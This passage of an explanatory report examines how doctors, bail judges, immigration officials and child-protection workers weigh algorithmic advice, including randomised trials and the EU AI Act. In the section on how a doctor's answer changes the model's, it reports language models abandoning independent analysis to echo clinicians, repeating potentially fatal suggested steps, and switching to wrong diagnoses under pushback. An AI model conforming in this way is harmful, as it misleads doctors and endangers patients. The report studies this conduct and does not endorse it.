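The experiments with mammograms and chest X-rays measured answers, so we learn little from them about how doctors think when the advice conflicts with their own view. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 68 novices (medical students or first-year doctors) and 12 experienced radiologists to think aloud. Each examined three lung scans and decided whether the patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

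Participants judged the first scan without advice. For the other two, they received one correct and one incorrect recommendation, supposedly from an AI that was right 90% of the time. The image and a table of lung measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so anyone who checked the advice against them could catch the error.

When the AI disagreed, doctors first compared their confidence in their own ability with their confidence in the AI's. If one was much stronger, they decided at once without rechecking the evidence. One novice had correctly recognised COPD, but when the AI disagreed she reasoned that she was no expert and changed her answer. Another participant made an intuitive override when he noted that the AI recommended "no COPD" but kept his own diagnosis without giving a reason.

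If neither belief was much stronger, doctors went back to the evidence, but often searched it selectively. Some only retraced the steps that had led to their first answer. Others looked for evidence that the AI was right. One had seen signs of COPD, but settled on emphysema, a milder diagnosis that was compatible with the AI's wrong advice. Others looked for a reason the AI might have failed. One blamed a single lung-density value and rejected the advice. The advice was wrong, but she could have dismissed correct advice in the same way.

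Doctors responded most reliably when they questioned their own reasoning as well as the AI's, and disagreement led to real rethinking only when they did both. One novice deliberately formed her view before reading the advice. When the AI's answer differed from hers, she admitted that it had confused her a little, went over the image again from top to bottom, considered what might support the AI's answer, and kept her correct diagnosis.

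Doctors who explained away the AI's advice were about as confident as those who weighed both sides, and they were more satisfied. As Kahneman and Klein would expect, a doctor's confidence in an override is a poor guide to how carefully she considered it.

### Who rethought and who dismissed

The table shows the results for the experienced radiologists and for the 47 novices in the main experiment, who saw the advice together with the scan.

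| Group | Correct without advice | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice | Common responses to disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 medical students | 81% | 87% | 46% | Deferring to the AI; rechecking only their own reasoning |
| 21 first-year doctors | 71% | 95% | 65% | Deferring to the AI; looking for reasons why it was right or wrong; weighing both sides |
| 12 experienced radiologists | 83% | 83% | 67% | Dismissing the AI; looking for reasons why it was right; weighing both sides |

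Some novices never noticed a disagreement because they had based their first impression on the AI's recommendation. The experienced radiologists all formed their own view from the image, but were then more likely to ignore correct advice that contradicted it. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from the novices', whether the advice was right or wrong, though a group of 12 is too small to detect anything but a very large difference.

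Half of the advice was wrong, which is unrealistically often. Jussupow and colleagues estimated that if the advice were right 90% of the time, the novices in the main experiment would be correct in about 87% of cases, up from 77% without advice but slightly below the 90% they would reach by accepting all of it. The same calculation for the experienced radiologists gives 82%, no better than the 83% they achieved without advice.

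Experience may not be the only reason the radiologists dismissed more advice. Eight of the 12 saw the AI's recommendation only after making their own assessment. Another 21 novices who received the advice in that order also ignored it more often than the novices who saw everything at once, though the two novice groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. Asking doctors to decide first seems to stop them from basing their judgement on the AI's but make them more likely to dismiss its advice. This trade-off also matters in trials where doctors give a diagnosis before seeing a language model's.

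A doctor who changes her mind after seeing AI advice has not necessarily reconsidered the scan. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents, who are still in training, why they had revised their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. When they changed the BI-RADS category, their reasons were split fairly evenly: the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, they trusted it more than themselves, or the reason was unclear. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

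## Doctors who give a diagnosis before seeing a language model's

Most AI tools for radiology produce a category or a probability. A language model can also read a doctor's reasoning and criticise it, so its designers have to choose whether the doctor gives a diagnosis before or after seeing the model's.

Whether the doctor's diagnosis or the model's comes first, the doctor may anchor on it, meaning she stays too close to it. When radiologists saw wrong suggestions about mammograms first, many anchored on them. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) describe sticking to a first impression as one of the two most common causes of faulty diagnostic reasoning, and say it appears more common in experts. In the meal experiment, having people decide first was one of the designs that reduced reliance on wrong advice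 but did not improve overall accuracy.

### A trial of both orders

Goh, Gallo and colleagues found in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) that GPT-4 barely improved doctors' diagnoses, although the model did far better alone. One proposed explanation was that the doctors were poor at prompting it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions for comparing its reasoning with a doctor's, so that the doctors didn't have to prompt it. They tested it on the same written cases with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine.

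In the AI-second group, doctors first worked through each case with ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They wrote down three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which produced its own analysis and a table comparing it with theirs. The table listed each possible diagnosis with its source (the doctor, the AI or both) and a short critique. Doctors then had to either keep or revise their answers.

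In the AI-first group, doctors pasted in only the case and read the AI's five diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. They could ask for the comparison afterwards. Both groups could discuss the case with the model. Physicians graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each came from.

| | Cases | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources (the AI-second group's first answers) | 146 | 75% |
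| AI-second group's final answers | 146 | 82% |
| AI-first group's answers | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% |

Doctors did significantly better with the AI in either order. The three-point gap between the orders could easily be due to chance, and Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a gap of ten. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval of about 1 to 16. This is only weak evidence for seeing the AI first, because it was one of several secondary measures in a trial the researchers call exploratory.

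Doctors still changed answers they had already written down. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Fourteen of the 43 doctors asked the model nothing beyond the required steps, and all 14 still revised something. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case again, because there was no comparison group that revised its answers without the AI. The scores also do not show that doctors weighed the advice well, because the AI was better than they were and they would also have improved by deferring to it.

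Everett and colleagues found gains that Goh and colleagues had not, and they credit the customised system, because doctors working unaided scored about the same in both trials, as did the model working alone. But the doctors' greater familiarity with generative AI may have helped, since only 8% of them had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

At least 95% of the doctors in each group said they would use the tool in their daily work and that it made them more confident in their diagnoses. The share open to using AI for complex reasoning rose from 91% to 99%. These doctors had volunteered for a study of AI, so others may be less keen. The AI-second group more often treated the model as a colleague, thanking it or praising its ideas.

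### How the doctor's answer changes the model's

The model had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but it often failed to do so. Everett and colleagues examined 58 encounters from two of the cases. In the AI-second group, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% for lists the model had produced without seeing the doctors' answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

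Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 versions of eight models on the same problem, using 61 published cases. Adding a doctor's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely to list it, on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. The added reasoning also recommended some harmful next steps. Physicians had rated some of these steps as potentially fatal, and GPT-4o repeated 78% of those at least once over 20 runs of each case.

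This makes a second opinion less useful as a check, because agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. Suppose that a doctor is right in 70% of cases and a model in 85%, that their errors are independent, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer a third of the time. If they agree, the diagnosis is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that the model copies the doctor in half of all cases. When they agree, the diagnosis is right only about 80% of the time, though the agreement looks the same to the doctor. In every 100 cases, the copying model would also give a different diagnosis in only about 14 of the 30 that the doctor gets wrong, compared with about 28 for the independent model.

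Arguing with the model afterwards may not reveal a wrong diagnosis. When a doctor's message argued for a different diagnosis, GPT-4o switched to it 100% of the time if the new diagnosis was right and 97% of the time if it was plausible but wrong. GPT-5 with extended reasoning seldom gave up a correct diagnosis, but when its own diagnosis was wrong, it accepted the right one only about a quarter of the time.

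For models that conform easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend obtaining the AI's diagnosis before entering any of the doctor's reasoning. Software could do this without showing the doctor the diagnosis first, by sending the model the case alone, storing the reply, and revealing it once the doctor has answered. Everett and colleagues' AI-second version did not work this way, so their AI-first group saw the advice earlier and also received advice that no doctor's answer had influenced. That second difference could explain some of the group's advantage.

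### Answering first on brain teasers

When people can choose whether to look at advice, answering first may make them more willing to look. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 British adults two puzzles known for their tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people think it costs 10.

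One group had no help. A second could click on ready-made questions to ChatGPT straight away. A third could do so only after a screen that invited them to answer alone first, which they could skip but almost nobody did. The replies were scripted and always correct.

| | Correct answers | ChatGPT questions used per person |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 33% | – |
| ChatGPT available at once | 49% | 0.63 |
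| Answered alone first: initial answer | 38% | – |
| Answered alone first: final answer | 67% | 1.33 |

People who answered first used ChatGPT about twice as much as those who did not, and they did not stick to their first answers. Hussein Keke and colleagues suggest that an initial attempt helps people notice when their intuition conflicts with another answer. They did not measure this directly, and seeing the same puzzle again may have made people suspect that their first answer was wrong.

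The result is relevant to tools such as the first version of AI Consult, which many clinicians in Kenya didn't open. It provides little evidence about automation bias, because following ChatGPT was always right. The participants also had no professional reputation at stake in their first answers, as a doctor might have. Even so, a third of the final answers in the best group were wrong, although participants could have got the correct one with one click.

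### Wrong advice to doctors trained in using AI

Training doctors to use AI critically is another possible safeguard, besides having them diagnose first. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. In the summer of 2025 they diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

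Physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. These averages include three cases with sound advice, and if both groups did equally well on those, the gap on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so making its use optional did not protect them. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice was worse for doctors than no advice.

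Nobody in that trial had to answer first. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that answering first would have given only partial protection. In it, 46 physicians answered questions unaided and then again with a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted the model's answer in 64% of the cases where they had been wrong and the model was right. When the model was wrong and they had been right, they kept their own answer 65% of the time.

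At those rates, the expert in the earlier example would get about 84 of the 100 cases right, one fewer than if she accepted all the advice unread. These doctors still changed their minds after committing to an answer, but they were not selective enough about which advice to accept.

How the model presented its advice seems to have mattered a great deal. When a citation supported the answer, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time instead of 34%, but resisted wrong advice 35% of the time instead of 92%. They apparently took the citation as a sign of quality even when the answer was wrong, much as people do with explanations.

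### Suggestions during the consultation

An assistant that listens to a consultation makes it harder to separate a doctor's judgement before advice from the judgement after it, because the assistant's suggestions change as the patient talks. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested one with 13 Spanish family doctors, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. The cases were deliberately hard, and doctors could submit up to three diagnoses.

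After adjustment, the doctors' list included the correct diagnosis in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was not significantly more accurate with the assistant. Consultations with it took 11% longer. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

In consultations with assistance, when the software's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 cases (56.9%). The software also ran unseen in the consultations without assistance, where doctors matched its wrong suggestions in 19 of 47 cases (40.4%). Doctors and software often make the same mistake independently, so only the difference between these rates can count as over-reliance. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points, and the data were compatible with anything from a slight reduction to an increase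 of 37 points. Studies that count every match with wrong advice as over-reliance will exaggerate the problem.

The assistant helped most in the hardest cases, but in the easiest quarter of cases doctors did 7.7 points worse with it. This may be because advice distracts doctors when their first impression is already right. However, the researchers judged each case's difficulty by how well doctors in the same study did without help, in only about three consultations per case. Some cases will have looked easy only because those few doctors were lucky, and doctors using the assistant would then seem to do worse on them even if the assistant had no effect.

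### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

In the studies so far, doctors did not learn whether they had been right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors immediate feedback in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (*PLOS Digital Health*) and found that the doctors still failed to correct a wrong AI.

The doctors treated 60 imaginary patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and learned whether the patient recovered. The labels did not predict who would recover. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, doctors rated how well the drug worked from 0 to 100.

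| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share given it | 89% | 56% | – |
| Effective drug: doctors' rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share given it | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: doctors' rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Following the labels may have distorted the evidence doctors remembered. In the first experiment, the average doctor saw about 19 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and 12 in the other group. Treated patients recovered at the same rate in both groups, but she had treated more patients in the first. A doctor who counts recoveries but forgets how many patients she treated in each group will conclude that the label was right. In the second experiment, the average doctor also saw about 13 of 19 untreated "less sensitive" patients recover, which should have made her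 doubt that the drug worked.

Trust in AI does not seem to explain the result. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their views of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to a classification can be reasonable when the disease is unfamiliar and nothing suggests the system is experimental. That is a better defence of the doctors' early decisions than of their final ratings, which they gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

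In the experiments, the doctors always saw the label before deciding. Asking for a decision before each label would probably have helped little with the first patients, because the doctors knew nothing about the disease. It might have helped later by making them treat both groups alike, giving them a fairer comparison. But once a doctor has learned a wrong rule from an AI, her first judgement of the next patient is no longer independent of the AI.

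### What order can and cannot fix

A doctor who answers first forms her own view, but answering first does not help her identify which advice to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

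The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it does not show how much the traffic light contributed. Other models may also catch planted errors more easily than natural ones, because they might make the same natural errors as ChatGPT. Still, a warning that appears mainly when advice is wrong can help a doctor decide which recommendations to follow, while having her diagnose first leaves her to judge every recommendation unaided.

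The models in all these experiments are older than the best ones now available. A stronger model is wrong less often, so a doctor who sees its answer first has fewer errors to anchor on, and one who sticks to her own answer misses out on more correct ones. This strengthens the case for showing the model's answer first if the only aim is accuracy on written cases. The case is weaker with real patients, because the model may not have been given what the doctor noticed in the room. If she reads its diagnosis before examining the patient, she may not look for anything that contradicts it.

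A sensible compromise is for the doctor and the model to each make a diagnosis before either receives the other's. The software could then show a comparison only when the two differ, with the evidence for each. None of these trials tested that arrangement, and it would take extra time in every case. But it would give the hospital a record of what the doctor thought before the advice, which AI-first designs cannot provide. Once the correct diagnosis is known, the hospital could count how often the doctor gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing the model's, and how often she rejected a better one.

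## Bail judges, and officials who must give reasons for disagreeing

Bail judges seldom learn whether they needed to keep a defendant in jail, whereas hospitals can often find out later whether a diagnosis was right. This is because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside. The lack of feedback makes it hard for judges to learn from experience and for researchers to tell whether judges are right to override a risk score.

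### From a score to a recommendation

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until trial. She can release him on a promise to return, add conditions such as supervision, or set money bail, which he must pay before he can leave. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely he is to miss a court date or be arrested again if she releases him.

The score can be a simple sum of points. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes a checklist that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013. It gave points for facts such as an earlier failure to appear in court or another pending case. A total of up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

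Someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable before a defendant's total on the risk checklist can become a recommendation. In June 2011 a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. That covered 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. A cut-off of 4 points instead of 14 would have matched what judges were already doing. The checklist had not changed, so the recommendation reflected the legislature's wish for more lenient bail, not a new prediction about any defendant.

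A judge who overrides such a recommendation may disagree with the prediction, or she may accept it but want a stricter or more lenient policy. A fair test of her accuracy has to separate these two reasons.

### Judging decisions whose alternative never happened

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Software scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and again for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins.

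Judges could override the software's recommendations for any reason. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

By law, these judges could consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. So if two judges release the same share of defendants, the judge whose released defendants commit less misconduct is more accurate. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm in the same way. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule of releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. This method did not penalize judges for being stricter or more lenient than the official recommendations.

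The algorithm would have released some people the judge jailed, and nobody knows what those people would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated their behaviour in four steps.

1. The court's rota assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar mixes of defendants.
2. The researchers took all the defendants below a given risk score. Some judges had released nearly all of them and others fewer. Plotting each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate gave a line, which the researchers extended to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates how much misconduct would follow if the court released every defendant below that score.
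3. They repeated this for other scores, which gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate.
4. They compared each judge's actual misconduct rate with the algorithm's at her own release rate.

The second step involves only a little guesswork, because many judges released almost everyone with a low score. A more cautious version, which extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, gave nearly the same result.

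### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm and 10% more accurate. On average, the misconduct rate among defendants the judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 69% of judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release, though the margin of error runs from roughly 41% to 97%.

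Judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% committed misconduct. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. These figures imply that only about 9% of the defendants they detained would have committed misconduct if released, a lower rate than among those they did release. The 9% is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change it a lot.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the algorithm used. Years of experience made no significant difference, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

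The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used private information, which the algorithm did not have. The researchers built statistical models that predicted each judge's decisions from the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges were more accurate than the models of their own decisions, while the others were less accurate than theirs. Unlike Goldberg's clinicians, who saw only test scores, these judges had private information, and a few used it well.

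Most of the extra information came from a written report, because judges generally decided before the video hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The weaker judges were harsher than the better ones on defendants who lived out of state or had no telephone number, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more lenient when a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to other people, which did predict it. A judge who relies on an out-of-state address is using a fact that the algorithm lacked, not simply acting on a first impression. But the address has little bearing on the outcome, so it is not a "broken leg" that would justify overriding the algorithm.

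The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed.

In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic facts such as race, while the better ones gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The better judges also set money bail less often and ordered supervision or drug and alcohol conditions more often. If those conditions prevent misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage came from setting them rather than from predicting misconduct more accurately.

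These comparisons are only suggestive. The results for individual judges were too noisy to identify the top 10%, so the "better" group includes every judge with more than a 10% estimated chance of matching or beating the algorithm. Still, judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

### A trial in which advice changed little

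All the judges in that city saw the algorithm's advice, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, addresses that question. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (*PNAS*, 2025). In each case the judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature. In a random half of the cases, the judge first received advice from the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history.

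Randomisation helps with the missing outcomes because both halves should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge releases fewer of these people in one half, she must have imposed unnecessary bail on more of them there, although nobody can identify which ones.

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but did not make the decisions significantly more accurate. Following the recommendations automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear reduction in the number of people who reoffended after release. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, now an old language model, and it was also harsher than the judge.

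The trial covered only one judge, who could belong to the skilled minority that Angelova and colleagues found. The analysis also used interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not as the final result.

### What counts as an error

The two studies seem to disagree about whether the algorithm would do better alone, partly because they define error differently. Angelova and colleagues fix the number of people released and compare how well judges and the algorithm choose them. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluate the algorithm's recommendations as given, so a cut-off that recommends bail too readily counts against the algorithm even if the algorithm ranks defendants well.

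Suppose, for example, that 25 of 100 defendants would reoffend if released. The judge orders bail for 25 people, including 8 of those who would reoffend. The official policy recommends bail for the 45 people with the highest scores, including 17 who would reoffend. Of the 25 people with the highest scores, 11 would reoffend.

| | Unnecessary bail | Released and reoffended | Total errors | Total if unnecessary bail counts double | Total if reoffending counts double |
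|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 17 | 17 | 34 | 51 | 51 |
| Algorithm, official cut-off (45 people) | 28 | 8 | 36 | 64 | 44 |
| Algorithm, judge's bail rate (25 people) | 14 | 14 | 28 | 42 | 42 |

When the algorithm is set to the judge's own bail rate, it does better than the judge however unnecessary bail and reoffending are weighted. With the official cut-off, it does slightly worse if the two errors count equally, much worse if unnecessary bail counts more, and better if reoffending counts more. A court can correct a harsh cut-off by moving it, but poor ranking calls for a better score or a judge with better information.

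In the real trial, the judge was clearly better than the algorithm overall only if one unnecessary order of cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ends in reoffending. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The algorithm was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tested.

Error is even harder to define in sentencing, because judges may have aims other than preventing crime. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson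 and Doleac also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

The pattern of departures suggests that the judges had aims besides predicting reoffending. A judge might, for instance, show mercy to a young offender because he seems less to blame, while accepting that young people reoffend more. That leniency would be defensible as a sentence, even though it would be poor as a prediction. Counting it as an intuitive override would assume that the algorithm's goal was the only proper one.

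### A recommendation as protection from blame

Judges also have reputations to consider. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the public may hear about it, but nobody can prove that a person she jailed would have caused no trouble. Albright argues that a lenient recommendation makes release safer for judges, who can point to the recommendation if something goes wrong.

Kentucky's 2011 law offered a good test of whether a recommendation changes judges' decisions. Judges could already learn a defendant's risk level, so in most cases the law added a recommendation but no new prediction. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the law, which made them a natural comparison group. Albright found that, for defendants just below the high-risk line, the recommendation raised the share given lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. This was a rise of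 30–40%, since only about 16% of similar defendants just above the line received lenient bail. The estimate is a range because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which they had apparently done in only about 80% of cases before.

The effect appeared even where the risk level could have given the judge almost no new information. Among people facing minor charges who had no risk factors, lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

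This fits the idea that the recommendation protected judges from blame, but Albright did not measure blame directly. Some judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature. Others may have found it easier to agree, since the law required a reason only from those who disagreed. The study measured the judges' decisions but not what the defendants did next, so it does not show whether the extra leniency was wise.

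Albright suggests that fear of blame could also explain why some judges in the mid-Atlantic city became harsher after hearing about a violent crime. They may have misjudged the risk, or they may have expected closer scrutiny of their next mistake. Training in how to weigh evidence would help only if they had misjudged the risk. Employees who override their company's software can also fear blame.

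### Who has to give a reason

Kentucky judges made bail decisions in a few minutes on the telephone with a court officer. A judge who wanted to override the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few spoken words, such as "flight risk", were enough. Albright's figures imply that judges still set money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

"Flight risk" is also a poor reason, because the chance that a defendant will not return to court is already part of what the score estimates, so the phrase does not identify anything the algorithm missed. It resembles the stock reasons prescribers select when they dismiss drug alerts.

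The UK's Home Office has a similar rule, with potentially harsher effects. Its software, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which migrants officials should consider for particular decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International obtained internal documents about IPIC through freedom-of-information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment* (2024), officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argues that officials with heavy caseloads will be tempted to approve recommendations without checking them.

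The evidence for the rule is fairly good, though it comes from the tool's critics. In a 2025 press release from Privacy International, lawyers for migrants said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. The Home Office says, in an account quoted in a decision notice from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that staff can accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. But an official without a target can still prefer the option that takes less work. Neither side has given figures on how often officials accept wrong recommendations, so the rule's effect on decisions is unknown. Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC in August 2025.

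In both places, agreeing with the software takes less effort than disagreeing. Kentucky's recommendations were always lenient, so a judge who took the easier option let someone go home without paying. Training materials for IPIC, however, mention recommendations about deportation and the conditions of immigration bail, so the easier option there may be to act against someone.

### What European law requires

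Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and stay aware of automation bias, a possible tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". The Act names no other cognitive bias, so it has no matching duty to warn people about clinging to their own first judgement.

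Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. These include those used in law enforcement, employment and credit assessment. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices will take effect in 2028. IPIC falls outside the Act in any case, because the UK has left the EU.

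Making officials aware of automation bias may not do much to reduce it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the law focuses on the companies that provide AI and gives too little weight to design and working conditions as causes of the bias. Skitka's experiments support them in part, because even the training that helped her students reduced only one type of error. An immigration official who knew all about automation bias might still accept the algorithm's advice if he had a backlog to clear and had to fill in a form each time he disagreed.

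### Should disagreement take more effort?

Most overrides in the mid-Atlantic city made decisions worse, which is the best argument for making people justify them. A judge who has to state a reason may notice that she does not have one. If the reason is recorded, the defendant's lawyer can challenge it, and the court can later check whether reasons of that kind tend to be sound.

However, requiring reasons can discourage good overrides as well as bad ones. Suppose that 40 of a judge's 100 overrides improve the decision and 60 make it worse. If the extra work deters her from making a random half of them, she loses 20 improvements and avoids 30 mistakes, a net gain of 10 right decisions. For a better judge, with 60 overrides that improve the decision and 40 that make it worse, the same rule produces a net loss of 10. The better judges overrode about as often as the others, so a court could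 not spare them by applying the rule only to judges who override often.

The rule would work better if bad overrides were harder to justify than good ones. A court could refuse general phrases and ask for a specific fact that the score leaves out. It would reject "flight risk" but might accept a note that the defendant had just entered drug treatment. It would also accept an out-of-state address, so it would still need to find out which kinds of reason predict what defendants do. The court will usually learn the outcome when a judge releases someone against the advice, but to assess decisions to jail someone against the advice, it will need many cases and a method like that of Angelova and colleagues.

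Even a well-designed rule of this kind lets officials agree with the software without giving reasons, which invites automation bias. Requiring reasons for every decision would remove the imbalance, but it would add a great deal of writing and probably produce more stock phrases. Another option is to require reasons for certain outcomes, such as jailing or deporting someone, whether or not the software recommended them. Kentucky's law came close to this by accident, because judges could override its recommendation only by setting money bail. But officials would not have to explain careless releases, which a court mainly concerned with preventing new crimes may not accept.

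## Child-protection workers shown a risk score

Most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to override. Child-protection workers in a Colorado trial were also free to override an algorithm's risk score, but children came to less harm when the workers could see it. A high score did not make the workers more likely to investigate a family. The trial is some of the strongest evidence that advice can improve experts' decisions even when they don't follow it.

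American child-protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year, and they cannot visit every family. Workers have minutes to decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends an investigator to the home, or "screen it out". If they screen it out, the family often never learns of the report. Missing a case can leave a child in danger, but an unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic.

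### A score that summarises the family's history

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a randomised trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Their February 2026 revision of the paper changed some of the results.

The software gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, a 15 meant 14% and a 20 meant 48%. If one child later went into care and another did not, the first had the higher score about 76% of the time.

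Most of the score's accuracy came from the household's past contact with the agency. Its inputs did not include race or the new report. Workers could look up nearly all of the inputs themselves, so the score saved them effort but gave them little information they could not have found. They also had information the score did not use, because they had heard what the caller alleged.

The workers' training stressed that the score should not determine on its own whether they investigated. By law, they had to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family had no history and a low score. A child with a long history might score 20, but workers should not investigate if the new report described nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

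Teams of usually four to six workers, led by a supervisor, met each weekday morning. Someone read out the report, and then a team member, typically the supervisor, looked up the scores. The team then talked until everyone agreed. Nobody had to consult the scores, but the teams wrote them in their notes for at least 73% of the children who had one.

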